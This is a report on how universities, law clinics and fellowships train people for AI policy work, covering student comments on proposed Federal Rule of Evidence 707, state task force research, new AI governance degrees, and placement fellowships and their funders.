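There is no final rule yet. The committee decided in May 2026 not to advance Rule 707, and *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, by its chair (Furman, 2026), sets out a new draft for further study. Under the draft, a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced the evidence, though a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The draft also requires notice to the other side and replaces the vague term "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence".

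### Who changed the draft

The new draft is closer to what the Syracuse students wanted. But at least ten other commenters also wanted the rule to require an expert, either always or by default. They included the American Civil Liberties Union and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people. Berger said the students' comment offered a perspective that the committee hadn't considered, but Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that opposed the rule, had already asked for a presumption similar to the students' main recommendation in a comment numbered 35 places earlier.

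The committee also disagreed with part of the students' argument. Capra called it a common misconception that the rule was meant to make AI evidence easier to admit, since current law already admits some such evidence without an expert. The draft may have changed because so many people read the original that way, in which case the students contributed by being among them.

Similar wording doesn't prove influence. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a non-profit, suggested limiting the rule to machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions. The new draft defines AI in nearly the same words, but so does the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and the committee could have copied the definition from the statute.

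Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reported that the recommendations of one commenter, Berkeley law professor Andrea Roth, appeared especially influential. Roth had the original idea for the rule, took part in the committee's November meeting and testified at a hearing in January. Even so, the new draft doesn't use the phrase she proposed, "computer-generated conclusions". Students who want to affect a rule would probably do better to start before the official notice, by helping someone already working on the problem.

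### Fitting the work into a term

The table compares the Rule 707 process with a typical American academic year.

| Date | Proposed Rule 707 | Academic year |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August 2025 | Comment period opens | Just before the autumn term |
| 5 November 2025 | The committee still has no comments | Late in the autumn term |
| 15 and 29 January 2026 | Public hearings | Start of the spring term |
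| 16 February 2026 | Comment period closes | Early in the spring term |
| 7 May 2026 | The committee considers the comments | Exams and graduation |
| After May 2029 | Earliest a rule could take effect | The first-year students of 2025–26 have graduated |

The last date follows from Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), which put any version of the rule more than three years away. Two of the Syracuse commenters were due to graduate in 2026 and 2028, so both should be practising lawyers by then.

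A six-month comment period suits a class. Students who start in late August have about 14 weeks to research and draft, and can file in December. If they wait until February, they can respond to the hearings, but the course may have ended. The judiciary's next comment period has almost the same dates, from 14 August 2026 to 15 February 2027 (U.S. Courts, 2026), so teachers can plan for it. Rule 707 isn't part of this round because the committee is still studying it.

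Agencies often give the public only 30 or 60 days to comment, and they don't schedule comment periods around academic terms. The Education Department's 2022 comment period opened in July, and the Cyberlaw Clinic filed on the final day, 12 September. Students who joined the clinic that autumn would have had at most a few weeks to contribute. In 2023 the Federal Election Commission took comments on AI in campaign advertising from mid-August to mid-October. The Cyberlaw Clinic commented jointly with Harvard's Election Law Clinic, so two sets of supervisors and students had to agree on a text about six weeks into the term.

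Clinics can manage short deadlines by keeping students for two terms or by having summer staff start the research. Work for a state body may be easier to schedule. Washington's legislature, for example, set the due dates of all three task force reports in advance, and the students finished the first part of their research in the autumn quarter, before the first report was due on 31 December 2024.

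### From student research to state law

The Washington State Attorney General's Office (2024), in *Inaugural Report of the Washington State Artificial Intelligence Task Force*, thanks the clinic in a footnote to a 14-page appendix on AI laws and proposals in the United States and abroad. The appendix covers federal policy president by president, then bills in Congress. It is a useful summary for a legislator who doesn't know what others have tried, and it matches the research the law school says its students did.

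The report's only recommendation is on a different subject. Washington had made it a crime to possess or share fabricated sexual images of a child, including AI-generated ones, but only if the child was identifiable. The task force wanted to remove that condition because it made the law harder to enforce.

Lawmakers followed the recommendation, which *Washington State AI Task Force Final Report* (Brewer, 2026) matches to Senate Bill 5105. The House passed the bill 93–0 on 3 March 2026 (Washington State Legislature, *House Bill Report 2ESSB 5105*, 2026), and the governor signed it on 25 March (BillSponsor, *Washington Senate Bill 5105*).

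The recommendation became law, but there is no evidence that the clinic's research led to it. Washington House Democrats' *Bipartisan Legislation to Strengthen Protections Against Sexual Exploitation Clears Both Chambers* (2026) credits close work with prosecutors, investigators and a task force on internet crimes against children. The students' spreadsheet might have helped by showing how other states handled such images. The law school's claim that its students helped shape the state's AI policy is fair only if it means they gave officials better information.

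Even the task force's own influence is easy to overstate. By July 2026, lawmakers had enacted four of its 11 recommendations in whole or in part, according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office (2026). The task force approved one of the four, a recommendation on companion chatbots, on 24 April, but the governor had signed new chatbot rules a month earlier (Nickelsburg, 2026, *Washington passes new AI laws to crack down on misinformation, protect minors*). The task force may have influenced that law before the vote, since four of its members were legislators and it circulated drafts widely. Another of the four was meant to make police disclose their use of AI, but Brewer notes that lawmakers applied it only to licence plate readers.

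### Advice to Connecticut's governor

Yale students came closer to a visible result. In December 2024, Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont, who had blocked a broad AI bill earlier that year, asked Yale professor Jeffrey Sonnenfeld for help. Sonnenfeld's Chief Executive Leadership Institute chose six students by interview, according to Government Technology. The project resembled a short practicum, except that the students did it over their winter break rather than as a course.

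The students reviewed other states' laws and helped interview business leaders and others. On 24 January 2025 the team gave the governor and his cabinet a 50-slide presentation. They reported that American legislators had introduced nearly 700 AI bills in 2024 and adopted 113, of which only two covered AI in general.

The team advised Lamont to apply existing laws, such as the state's ban on unfair trade practices, to AI and to add rules for sectors such as healthcare and finance. It also recommended a task force and a regulatory sandbox, in which businesses can test whether their AI systems comply with the law. Soon afterwards Lamont proposed a bill that adopted some of these suggestions.

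The timing is good evidence that the advice was useful to him, but weaker evidence that the students changed his mind, because he had already rejected a broad law before he asked for their help. They may have influenced the details, such as the sandbox, more than the general approach. A governor's bill still needs the legislature's approval.

When Harvard submitted its comment on campaign advertising, the Federal Election Commission had asked only whether it should start writing a new regulation. In September 2024 the commission decided not to, and said that its existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applied regardless of the technology a campaign used.

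### What a clinic's name can hide

A clinic's name doesn't always show what its students do. In the AI Law and Policy Clinic at the University of Michigan Law School, students represent courts, community organisations and legal service providers, and they develop and test AI tools that help people get legal assistance. The clinic carries five graded credits, more than most AI courses. Students should learn a lot about why a tool fails people who can't afford a lawyer, but the clinic's description doesn't mention legislation or AI developers.

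Georgetown Law's *My Clinic Win* (2025) describes a project in which two students from the school's Intellectual Property and Information Policy Clinic worked for Georgetown's own clinical programmes, which wanted to know whether to use AI in their teaching. The students surveyed teachers, fellows and students about concerns such as confidentiality, then wrote a guide to good practice. They also presented a public version of their method at a conference so that other schools could use it.

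CAIDP calls its training groups "AI policy clinics" on its *Kudos* page and refers to the people in them as research group participants. It runs the groups itself, outside any law school, and participants help with its research on national AI policies. This work can give them useful practice, but a law school clinic also gives students an outside client and a supervising lawyer who owes that client professional duties.

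CAIDP also campaigns on AI policy. In 2023 it asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate OpenAI and stop further commercial releases of GPT-4. Participants therefore learn from people with a declared position, which is fine as long as the participants know it. CAIDP submitted its comment on Rule 707 in the organisation's name, so it is unclear whether any participants worked on it.

### Little sign of work on frontier AI

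No clinic seems to have published work in 2026 on frontier developers, AI incident reporting or lawsuits over AI safety. Some clinics may be doing such work confidentially, but there are good reasons for it to be rare. Frontier developers can pay their own lawyers, and a lawsuit against one could outlast several classes of students and require expensive technical experts. Students who have accepted jobs at firms that represent AI companies may also have conflicts of interest.

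Smaller projects would be more realistic. California reviews the definitions in its frontier AI law each year, and a clinic could advise a non-profit that wants changes. A clinic could also help a hospital or local government affected by an AI incident work out whether the developer had to report it, and to whom.

### Agendas, places and independence

In client work, the client chooses the question, which is a common objection to it. Washington's students researched what the attorney general's office asked for, and Yale's started from a governor's wish for lighter regulation. Lawyers and policy advisers normally work within a client's aims, so students need to practise doing so. The risk is that a school's clients all want similar things. To avoid this, a clinic that advises an agency one year could work for people affected by that agency's software the next.

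Students without a client have biases too. One of the Syracuse students joined partly because she doesn't like using AI, and said testing several models reassured her that AI should never replace expertise. A supervisor could ask a team like this to write the best case for the proposed rule before deciding whether to oppose it.

The small number of student places is a bigger limitation. The Washington, Yale and Syracuse projects involved 24 students in total. Georgetown, which describes its clinical programme as the country's largest, has more than 300 students a year in 17 clinics, or about 18 per clinic. Most of those clinics aren't about technology. Public comment projects are easier to expand, because a class of 40 could divide up the research and file one comment. The class would still need someone with enough time and expertise to check the result.

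Funding could affect which clients a project takes and what it advises. The published accounts of the Washington, Yale and Syracuse projects don't list their funders. The Yale institute works with chief executives, and its team concluded that AI didn't need broad new regulation. Many people without business ties agree, so the conclusion doesn't show bias, but readers should be able to see who funded the work and whom the team interviewed.

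Better records would also help show how much influence students have. With the client's permission, a clinic could publish the original request, the students' final draft and the version the client used. Researchers could then check which recommendations first appeared in the students' work and which the client had already heard from someone else. Clients will sometimes refuse, especially when a draft contains legal advice, so the published cases will probably overrepresent successes.

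## Degrees and concentrations in AI policy

Students who want more than a single course or clinic can now take a degree, a minor or a concentration in AI policy. A concentration is a group of related courses inside a broader degree. Most of these programmes are so new that nobody has graduated from them, and two British master's degrees won't start until autumn 2027.

### Who can apply and what it costs

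The University of Oxford's law faculty and politics department will jointly run an *MSc in Law, Governance and Artificial Intelligence*, which won't require a law degree. Oxford hasn't published the official entry criteria yet, but it expects strong academic results and considers experience with data desirable though not essential.

Imperial College London's *AI, Economics and Policy* is a master's degree from its business school and computing department. It requires at least an upper second-class degree in a relevant subject. Imperial opened applications on 20 August 2026, while the degree was still subject to university approval and had no published fee. The first round closed on 29 September, and its applicants may not have known what the degree would cost.

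Brown University's *Online Master's in Data Science*, which focuses on policy, governance and society, is harder to enter. Applicants need two years of full-time work, a semester of statistics and some programming. Instead of a personal statement, they submit something they produced at work, such as a policy paper on privacy, and explain how it relates to data science or its governance. Many diplomats and newly qualified lawyers would have to take a programming course first.

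The fee page in Brown University's *Graduate* section lists tuition of $60,000 for eight courses. Brown's general online Master of Public Policy also has eight courses but costs $50,000.

Syracuse University's Maxwell School offers an 18-credit minor, the *AI Policy Undergraduate Minor*, to undergraduates in any subject. The University of Birmingham planned a full bachelor's degree, the *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy BSc*. Birmingham invited applications for September 2026 but has since stopped recruiting, and gives no reason.

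The other approach is to offer a concentration within a master's degree. Columbia's School of International and Public Affairs offers its master's students a concentration in *Technology Policy and Innovation*. Harvard Kennedy School is piloting a Technology concentration in its *Master in Public Policy* for two academic years from 2026–27.

| Programme | Length | Entry | Tuition | Project or placement |
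|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford MSc | 12 months | Strong academic record, law degree not needed | £34,850 (UK), £52,630 (overseas) | Group project |
| Imperial MSc | 1 year | Upper second-class degree in a relevant subject | Not set | Individual project or internship |
| Brown master's, online | 16 months or more | Two years' work, statistics, programming | $60,000 | Applied learning course |
| Birmingham BSc, closed | 3 years, or 4 with a placement | AAB at A level (school-leaving exams) and good GCSE maths | £9,535 a year (UK, 2025 entry) | Dissertation, optional placement year |
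| Maxwell minor | 18 credits | Any Syracuse undergraduate | Part of the bachelor's degree | None required |
| Columbia SIPA concentration | 15 credits | Place on the master's degree | Part of the master's degree | None required |
| Kennedy School concentration | Part of a two-year degree | Bachelor's degree and evidence of quantitative ability | $64,340 a year | Policy analysis for a client, about 10,000 words |

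### What students have to take

The balance of subjects in these degrees varies more than their titles suggest. Imperial College London's *MSc AI, Economics & Policy* has five core modules: two on law, one on the economics of AI, one on ethics, and an introduction to law, economics and Python. Students choose six or seven electives from a list of 20, all technical or about business. No module is mainly about how governments make policy, and more than half of the taught modules a student takes could be on subjects such as marketing, finance and blockchain.

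Of Brown's eight required courses, three cover data and machine learning, four cover ethics, policy, fairness and governance, and one is the applied project. None has law in its title, so a student who wants to read statutes closely would need to check the syllabuses first.

Oxford divides its degree into law and governance, computational methods, and a group project, but hasn't published how much each part counts. In the project, mixed teams with industry mentors find a real problem and develop "an AI or computational response". Students will learn to build a tool, as in Oxford's existing course for law and computing students, so those who want to learn to draft rules may have to rely on electives.

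When the University of Birmingham was still recruiting, its degree plan required 60 credits of mathematics and computing, a sixth of the usual 360 for a British bachelor's degree. Most of the other compulsory modules were in politics, policy analysis and research methods.

Syracuse University's *AI Policy Minor* describes an 18-credit minor at the Maxwell School, with two required AI courses, an introduction to policy analysis, one technical course and two electives. Only the two required AI courses, worth six credits in total, are certain to be mainly about AI. A course on digital mapping meets the technical requirement, so a student could finish the minor without learning to program.

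International affairs students in Columbia SIPA's concentration can choose any 15 credits from a long list that includes documentary film and impact investing, so they could finish without taking a course on AI. At the Kennedy School, the concentration seminar and electives take up 12 to 24 of the degree's 72 credits, depending on the concentration.

Some law schools teach AI law within the Master of Laws (LLM). At Berkeley, lawyers can earn a certificate in AI law and regulation as part of the degree, either online with one summer on campus or over two summers. The certificate's courses cover privacy, intellectual property, algorithmic bias and the EU's AI Act, according to The National Jurist's *Berkeley Law expands AI law and regulation LL.M. certificate offerings*. In London, Queen Mary's equivalent degree requires applicants to have studied law and gives students access to a legal clinic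 for start-ups and non-profits, according to UCAS. Brunel's accepts graduates in subjects such as philosophy and computer science as well as law (Prospects' *Artificial Intelligence, Law, and Technology LLM*).

None of the modules listed by Oxford, Imperial, Brown or Birmingham mentions frontier models or catastrophic risk. Brown's course on advanced topics in AI governance could well cover both, though, and several programmes teach how large language models work.

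Imperial's elective on formal methods for safe AI comes closest. Students use logic to check what an AI agent can and can't do, such as whether a payment program could ever send money without approval. This is valuable training for people who will certify AI systems, but such proofs are much harder for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

The Maxwell School is more direct, and its list of questions for the minor includes whether AI is an existential threat and whether the United States should ban chip exports to China. One autumn 2026 course at Columbia SIPA starts from the dispute between AI "boomers" and "doomers". How much a student learns about this subject will probably depend more on the choice of courses than on the degree title.

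### What each "first" programme is first at

At least five universities or schools have called a programme in this area the first of its kind. Most of these claims depend on a qualifier that headlines can easily omit.

In May 2026 the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government (MBRSG) in Dubai launched a Master in Innovation Management and AI Governance. MBRSG (2026) called it the first in the world "for government leaders". Students take weekend classes, partly online, and write a dissertation worth a third of the 180 credits. The degree takes 18 months full-time or two years part-time.

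The school may be right about that narrow group, but Edarabia's *UAE's MBR School of Government launches world's first Master in AI governance* omits the qualifier. The broader claim is hard to defend because Brown had planned to start its own degree in September 2025 that would require an advanced course on AI governance. The Dubai degree may be the first with "AI governance" in its title, but that matters much less to a student.

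Lee and Singleton, in *Imperial launches UK's first master's degree*, describe Imperial's degree as the first in the country to combine technical AI training with economics, law and governance. The University of Birmingham already has a master's in AI and government with core modules in programming, data science and AI policy. Another Birmingham master's prepares law graduates for AI's regulatory challenges and expects good A-level maths, according to Masters Compare. Economics is therefore the most distinctive part of Imperial's degree. Ethier (2026), in *Imperial Launches UK's First Master's On AI's Economic & Policy Fallout*, writes only that the degree is "billed as" the first.

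Birmingham also called its bachelor's degree the UK's first undergraduate programme to bridge technology and governance, and it may have been the first offered.

Berkeley announced "the first-ever law degree with a focus on artificial intelligence", according to Bloomberg Law's *UC Berkeley to Offer Advanced Law Degree With Specific AI Focus*. The degree is an ordinary Master of Laws with a new certificate, which Berkeley designed in consultation with an industry group that included people from Meta and Anthropic. Their involvement should keep the content practical, but students should still ask how much of it reflects the interests of companies that the law regulates.

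Columbia Engineering (2026) made the vaguest claim, calling its new technical master's in AI the first with "such comprehensive cross-disciplinary concentrations". It gives policy as an example of a concentration, but nobody can test the claim without knowing what counts as comprehensive.

### A degree, a concentration or an elective

An elective is the quickest way for a school to teach AI policy. In autumn 2026 Princeton added a graduate course on the dual-use aspects of AI and robotics, and a policy task force on AI (Princeton School of Public and International Affairs, *From AI to Immigration, New Courses and Task Forces Tackle Issues*, 2026). One professor can prepare such a course, and the school can drop it if few students enroll.

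A degree needs far more teaching than a concentration. If a full-time professor teaches four courses a year, a new degree with eight courses takes two full-time posts, not counting project supervision. A concentration with three new courses takes three-quarters of a post, because its students take their other courses with everyone else.

Hiring is also slow. The Kennedy School planned to start reviewing applications for a technology policy post on 1 December 2025, according to AcademicJobs' *Technology and Public Policy Search (open rank)*. The Harvard Gazette reports that Stephen Casper, one of the school's two new professors of AI and policy, arrived the following summer.

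Schools can fill the gap with part-time teachers. Adjuncts make up 25 of the 33 people Columbia SIPA lists for its concentration and four of the six Brown lists for its degree. But a degree has to run every year, and a practitioner who takes a new job may leave a required course without a teacher.

Approval adds more delay, and the content can go out of date in the meantime. Imperial announced its degree in summer 2026, and the first students will start in September 2027 and finish about a year later. By comparison, New York replaced its frontier AI law about three months after the governor signed it.

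Broad course titles reduce this problem. Syracuse teaches its required AI policy course under a "Selected Topics" code, which probably lets the teacher change the content without proposing a new course. Oxford will confirm its electives every year. However, applicants know less in advance about what they will study.

A two-year pilot inside an existing degree, like the Kennedy School's, is probably the best choice for most schools. The Kennedy School is also considering a separate degree, and the pilot lets it see which courses fill and whether it can staff them before it commits to one. Duke University's Sanford School of Public Policy has likewise added a technology policy concentration to its master's degree for experienced policy leaders. A concentration still needs at least one required course on AI governance, or it may end up as loose as Columbia's.

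### Specialist or general training

The main argument for a specialist degree is that its parts fit together. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who was interim director of Brown's Data Science Institute when the degree launched, argued that people could learn the necessary skills separately "but not as a cohesive unit" (Brown University's *Brown launches online master's degree in data science*). Brown's students take machine learning and a course on fairness in the same semester, so they can apply each to the other. A student who takes electives in three departments may get the same introduction to language models three times and never reach more advanced material.

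Harvard Kennedy School argues that a policymaker without technical knowledge "writes rules for systems they don't understand", and that technologists and ethicists have gaps too. Because the school wants every public leader to understand policy, technology and ethics, its argument supports changing the general degree at least as much as creating a specialist one. Over the next decade, it aims to train 600 public sector technologists and 6,000 technologically informed leaders, or ten generalists for every specialist.

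The best argument for a general degree is that it keeps more careers open. A JD lets a graduate qualify as a lawyer in the United States, which a master's in AI governance doesn't. An MPP graduate has studied economics, statistics and negotiation, which are still useful if an agency moves its AI team to housing policy. Specialist knowledge of AI rules also loses value quickly when the rules change.

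General degrees can cost much more, though. Two years of tuition at the Kennedy School costs about $129,000 at current rates, before financial aid.

The choice between a specialist and a general degree depends mostly on the student's existing qualifications and experience. A lawyer or civil servant with ten years' experience doesn't need another general qualification and could gain a lot from a year at Oxford or Brown. A new graduate without a profession would usually do better with a law or policy degree and several technical electives, especially while the specialist degrees have no track record for employers to judge.

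### No figures on admissions or jobs

None of the specialist programmes seems to have published how many people applied, what share it admitted or what its graduates do. It is too early for Oxford and Imperial to do so. Brown's first students cannot finish before December 2026, and Brown University's *Online Master of Science in Data Science* lists possible careers but no employment results. Berkeley's certificate has attracted people from more than 40 countries, but that doesn't show how many students it has had.

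The Maxwell minor took its first students in autumn 2025 (Maxwell School's *New AI Policy Minor to Grapple with Analytical, Practical and Ethical Questions* (2025)), but the school doesn't report how many enrolled. The school advertises that workers with AI skills earn 56% more on average. That figure isn't about people with the minor, and it probably includes many engineers.

In *Syracuse University's new AI Policy minor helps students applying to jobs*, McVige (2026) quotes one student who said AI skills stood out to a few companies he applied to. The Kennedy School publishes employment data, but they cover its whole MPP class of 2025, which graduated before the Technology concentration began.

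## From the classroom into government

There is no record yet of where graduates of the new AI policy degrees work, but fellowships already place dozens of people in governments and think tanks each year. These fellowships are temporary jobs in a host office, for which a non-profit selects, trains and usually pays the fellows. A fellowship can be a step between a clinic or internship and a permanent post.

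Students have to plan early. Someone finishing a Master of Public Policy in May 2027 would have had to apply for a fellowship from Horizon, a non-profit in Washington, by 30 August 2026. Horizon's ten weeks of training are remote and part-time, so they fit around classes. Fellows have to be able to start full-time work by August 2027. TechCongress, which places fellows in congressional offices, would suit fewer policy students because it looks for people with a background in technology.

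Some fellows stay in government after their fellowships. The Washington Examiner article *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* describes two Horizon fellows who worked on export controls, one at a House committee and one at the agency that administers the controls. Both received offers to continue in government. Other fellows go to think tanks, international bodies or companies.

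### How three fellowships work

The Horizon Institute for Public Service places fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. It had placed more than 80 since 2022 and was training another 35 in 2026, its largest cohort so far, according to its *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026).

TechCongress fellows spend three weeks learning how Congress works and another three finding an office, according to its *Application & Fellowship Resources*. They then do much the same work as other staff, which can include writing legislation and preparing hearings (*The Congressional Innovation Fellowship*). TechCongress placed 14 fellows in 2025 and aimed for 20 in 2026, but its *Where They're Serving* lists 15. Nine of the 15 have AI among their listed duties. Eight work for Democrats, six for Republicans and one for the House Appropriations Committee.

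The closest European equivalent is the Talos Network fellowship. It starts with eight weeks of online reading and guest speakers, followed by a week in Brussels. Many fellows then spend four to six months at a host organisation, most often a think tank. The Centre for Future Generations, for example, took three fellows in October 2025, with Talos paying for the placements (Centre for Future Generations' *Welcoming the October 2025 intake of Talos Fellows*). Fellows on the placement track who don't find a host still get the training, so there are more fellows than placements.

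| | Horizon | TechCongress | Talos Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1–2 years | About 10 months, or 12 for senior fellows | About 9 weeks, then 4–6 months if placed |
| Pay | $78,000–$190,000 or more a year | $6,500 a month for early-career fellows in 2027 | Placement costs Talos about €20,000 for six months |
| Fellows in 2025 | More than 80 in total since 2022 | 14 | About 50 a year |
| Fellows in 2026 | 35 | 15 | About 50 a year |
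| Reported careers afterwards | A "large majority" stay in policy and public service | About a third each in government, civil society and industry | 58 of 83 alumni in AI policy and safety roles |

Horizon and TechCongress both report that every fellow has found a placement. This is less impressive because someone other than the host pays each fellow's salary.

Shorter fellowships are more like research apprenticeships. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* offers £12,000 for three months in London. The IAPS fellowship paid $15,000 for three months in summer 2026, or $22,000 for senior fellows. Both are better suited to people who want to work at a think tank than to those who want to learn how a ministry runs.

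TechCongress has the most detailed conflict rules of the three. Fellows sign a statement that they have no conflicting interests, which covers past and future jobs and the finances of a partner or dependant. They must also follow the ethics rules for congressional staff. According to TechCongress' *about us*, the organization takes no corporate money, no funder provides more than a quarter of the budget, and funders have no say in who becomes a fellow or where they work. The rules for fellows and the rules for funders are both needed, since a fellow with no conflicts could still depend on a funder who has some.

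### What employers ask for

Congress has few AI specialists. According to Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign Congress is...*, no House member appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI. In most offices one person covers AI along with several other subjects, and technical knowledge tends to come from committee staff. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was hiring an AI fellow for the Congress that starts in January 2027.

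The table compares that job with the entry requirements of the three fellowships.

| Position | Degree or experience | Technical skill | Written test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon, 2027 | No policy experience needed; students must graduate by summer 2027 | Interest in emerging technology | None listed |
| TechCongress, early-career, 2027 | Recent graduate technical degree, or two to six years' experience | Some technical ability, and skill at explaining technology | Policy memo and two essays |
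| Talos, spring 2026 | Bachelor's degree in any subject | Machine learning or public policy background preferred | 90-minute task |
| Moran's office | None reported | Expertise in AI, policy research or national security | None reported |

Only TechCongress requires technical ability, and none of the four requires a law degree or a degree in AI policy. But none is a job at a regulator. The EU AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models under the AI Act, the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, and American state agencies may well want more legal or engineering training. An office that checks developers' safety tests needs at least some people who can run such tests, and few law or policy courses teach that. Talos also strongly prefers EU citizens because many important jobs in EU institutions are closed to everyone else.

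Policy schools seem to prepare applicants best for the written tests, because their students write memos throughout the degree. A closed-book exam on the AI Act, like Houston's, is worse preparation for a TechCongress application. The closest practice for what TechCongress calls "tech-translation" is in Stanford's governance lab, where students explain how regulators could use their test. TechCongress doesn't forbid applicants to use AI, but reminds them that everyone else has the same language models.

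### Free courses and training for officials

Some training for these jobs is free. BlueDot's *Frontier AI Governance* is an online course that takes about 40 hours, roughly the work for one credit at an American law school. Students take it over six days or six weeks. Each of the six units combines four or five hours of reading and exercises with a two-hour small-group discussion led by someone who works in the field.

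The course covers how governments and institutions can steer frontier AI, but not company compliance. Someone with a law degree could use it to quickly fill a gap in their training, especially if they had taken a survey course with only one class on frontier models. However, the course includes no client work or placement, and a student who has never read a statute closely won't learn to do so in its 40 hours.

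BlueDot lists 25 organisations where it says its alumni work, including OpenAI, the European Commission and NATO. The list doesn't show how many alumni work at each or when they got their jobs. Since BlueDot recruits people who already work in policy, law and national security, some may have had the same job before they enrolled. The list also includes Horizon and Talos. If someone took BlueDot's course, became a Talos fellow and then joined the European Commission, BlueDot, Talos and the person's university could all count that career as a success.

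Horizon also runs a part-time Career Accelerator, which offers mentoring, application help and grants of up to $100,000. Its first two cohorts had more than 60 participants and received about $400,000 in grants, an average of less than $7,000 per participant.

Serving officials need a different kind of course. Georgetown University's *Congressional Technology & Policy Fellowship* is open to congressional staff of both parties who develop policy, draft legislation or oversee programmes. Despite its name, it is a course rather than a placement. Participants use case studies to learn how technology affects whether a law works in practice, and receive a certificate (Georgetown University's *Congressional Technology & Policy Fellowship*). This is closer to teaching officials to deliver public services than to regulate AI developers. One clear advantage over a degree is that participants can use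 what they learn on a bill they are already working on.

### Whether the training causes the careers

Harvard Kennedy School's plan to train thousands of technologically informed leaders assumes that teaching changes what graduates later do in office. Alumni lists can't show whether it does, because schools and fellowships choose people who were likely to succeed anyway.

Talos's figure of 58 out of 83 alumni, or 70%, doesn't show how many of those careers depended on the fellowship. If 55% of all 83 alumni would have found similar jobs without it, about 46 of the 58 careers would have happened anyway, and the fellowship would have added 12. Nobody knows the true share, but it could easily be high. In a later notice, Talos Network said it looks for "mission-aligned people who take frontier AI risk seriously", and such people would probably have looked for this work anyway. Talos ranked second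 as a source of policy talent in a 2025 survey of AI safety organisations. Employers evidently like its fellows, but that could be because Talos selects well.

The evidence on Horizon has the same weakness. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation for donors, reports that all the fellows interviewed felt the programme had influenced their decision to enter public service, but people who have just had a well-paid fellowship aren't well placed to say what they would have done without it. The evaluation also concludes that it is too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence.

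An oversubscribed course could provide a much better test. Suppose 200 qualified students apply for 50 places in a seminar on AI governance. The teacher fills the places by lottery, and researchers contact all 200 applicants three years later. If 45% of the admitted students and 35% of the others work in AI policy, the best estimate is that admission raised the share by 10 points. But with so few students, the margin of error is about 16 points either way, so the seminar might have had no effect. Running the same lottery for three years would cut the margin to about nine points.

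The researchers should count everyone who won a place, including students who dropped out, because those who finish are probably the most committed. They could also ask admitted and rejected students to write a memo on an unfamiliar bill a year after the seminar, and have examiners mark it without knowing who attended. This would help separate the effect of what students learned from the effect of the contacts they made. Some rejected students will take BlueDot's course instead, so the result would show how much the seminar adds to what is already available.

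Teachers who dislike lotteries could compare applicants who scored just above the admission cut-off with those who scored just below it. Fellowships could do the same, although a programme with 15 places would need many years of data.

Even a clear effect on careers wouldn't show an effect on policy. A reader of Talos Network's fundraising post asked whether its fellows do more to reduce catastrophic risk than the people their hosts would otherwise have hired. If the next-best candidate was almost as good, the fellowship may change who holds a job but not much of what the office does. TechCongress tells applicants that fellows rarely get a bill passed.

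The claim that these schools shape future policy is therefore plausible but unproven. It is most convincing when an office would otherwise have nobody who understood the subject, which seems to be common in Congress.

### Who pays for the advice

American law lets non-profits pay the salaries of fellows who work in Congress or federal agencies. In 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, had set aside nearly $3 million for what became Horizon's first cohort. The foundation's main donors are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Many effective altruists worry about AI catastrophe. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had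 a Horizon fellow.

Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest and accused the AI industry of inserting its staff into Congress. The accusation is partly wrong, because Open Philanthropy is a foundation, not an AI company. But Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and critics argued that strict licensing would protect the leading companies from competitors. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy, and the foundation's spokesperson argued that rules for frontier models would burden those companies most.

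The more serious worry is that fellows could narrow the advice Congress receives without anyone telling them to. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that attention to existential danger would draw lawmakers away from bias, misinformation and privacy. If a donor pays only for experts on catastrophic risk, a congressional office gets free help with that subject and none with, for example, faulty benefits software.

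Horizon replies that it takes no policy positions, doesn't screen applicants for their beliefs and lets the host direct each fellow's work. By late 2025 it had placed fellows with nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices, and some fellows had published criticism of apocalyptic arguments about AI. But Politico found a 2022 Open Philanthropy document that said the fellowship would consider people who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks. The same document said it valued ideological diversity and didn't expect candidates to hold any particular worldview. Horizon's later web page omitted this language.

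Influence on particular laws is hard to show. The Washington Examiner points out that Senator Jim Banks hosted a Horizon fellow and later introduced a bill to give American customers priority for advanced chips. His office didn't say whether the fellow had worked on it. Banks, like the Connecticut governor whom students advised, may have welcomed help with something he already wanted to do.

Funding records can show how dependent a programme is on one donor. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024, based on tax filings. Moskovitz and Tuna's Good Ventures gave $11.8 million, or 39%, well above the 25% limit that TechCongress sets for a single funder. Another $14 million came through two organisations that pass on other people's donations, so the filings don't identify the original donors. Horizon says it takes no corporate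 or government funding, according to fundsforNGOs.

Talos has found that relying on one donor can also lose it placements. Most of its money has come from Coefficient Giving, and some European institutions hesitate to accept staff paid entirely by a single American funder. Talos was therefore looking for other donors, and the Future of Life Institute's *Talos Network* (2026) records a $129,000 grant from the institute. That may reassure hosts worried about a single funder, but the institute also campaigns on AI risk, so its grant does less to widen the range of views among Talos's funders.

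The dispute became more political in 2026. Forlini (2026) reported in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Trump administration attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom". Crozier (2026) reported in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that allies of Anthropic backed organisations that warn about AI's harms. An office could now turn away a capable fellow because of who pays the fellow's salary, regardless of the fellow's own views.

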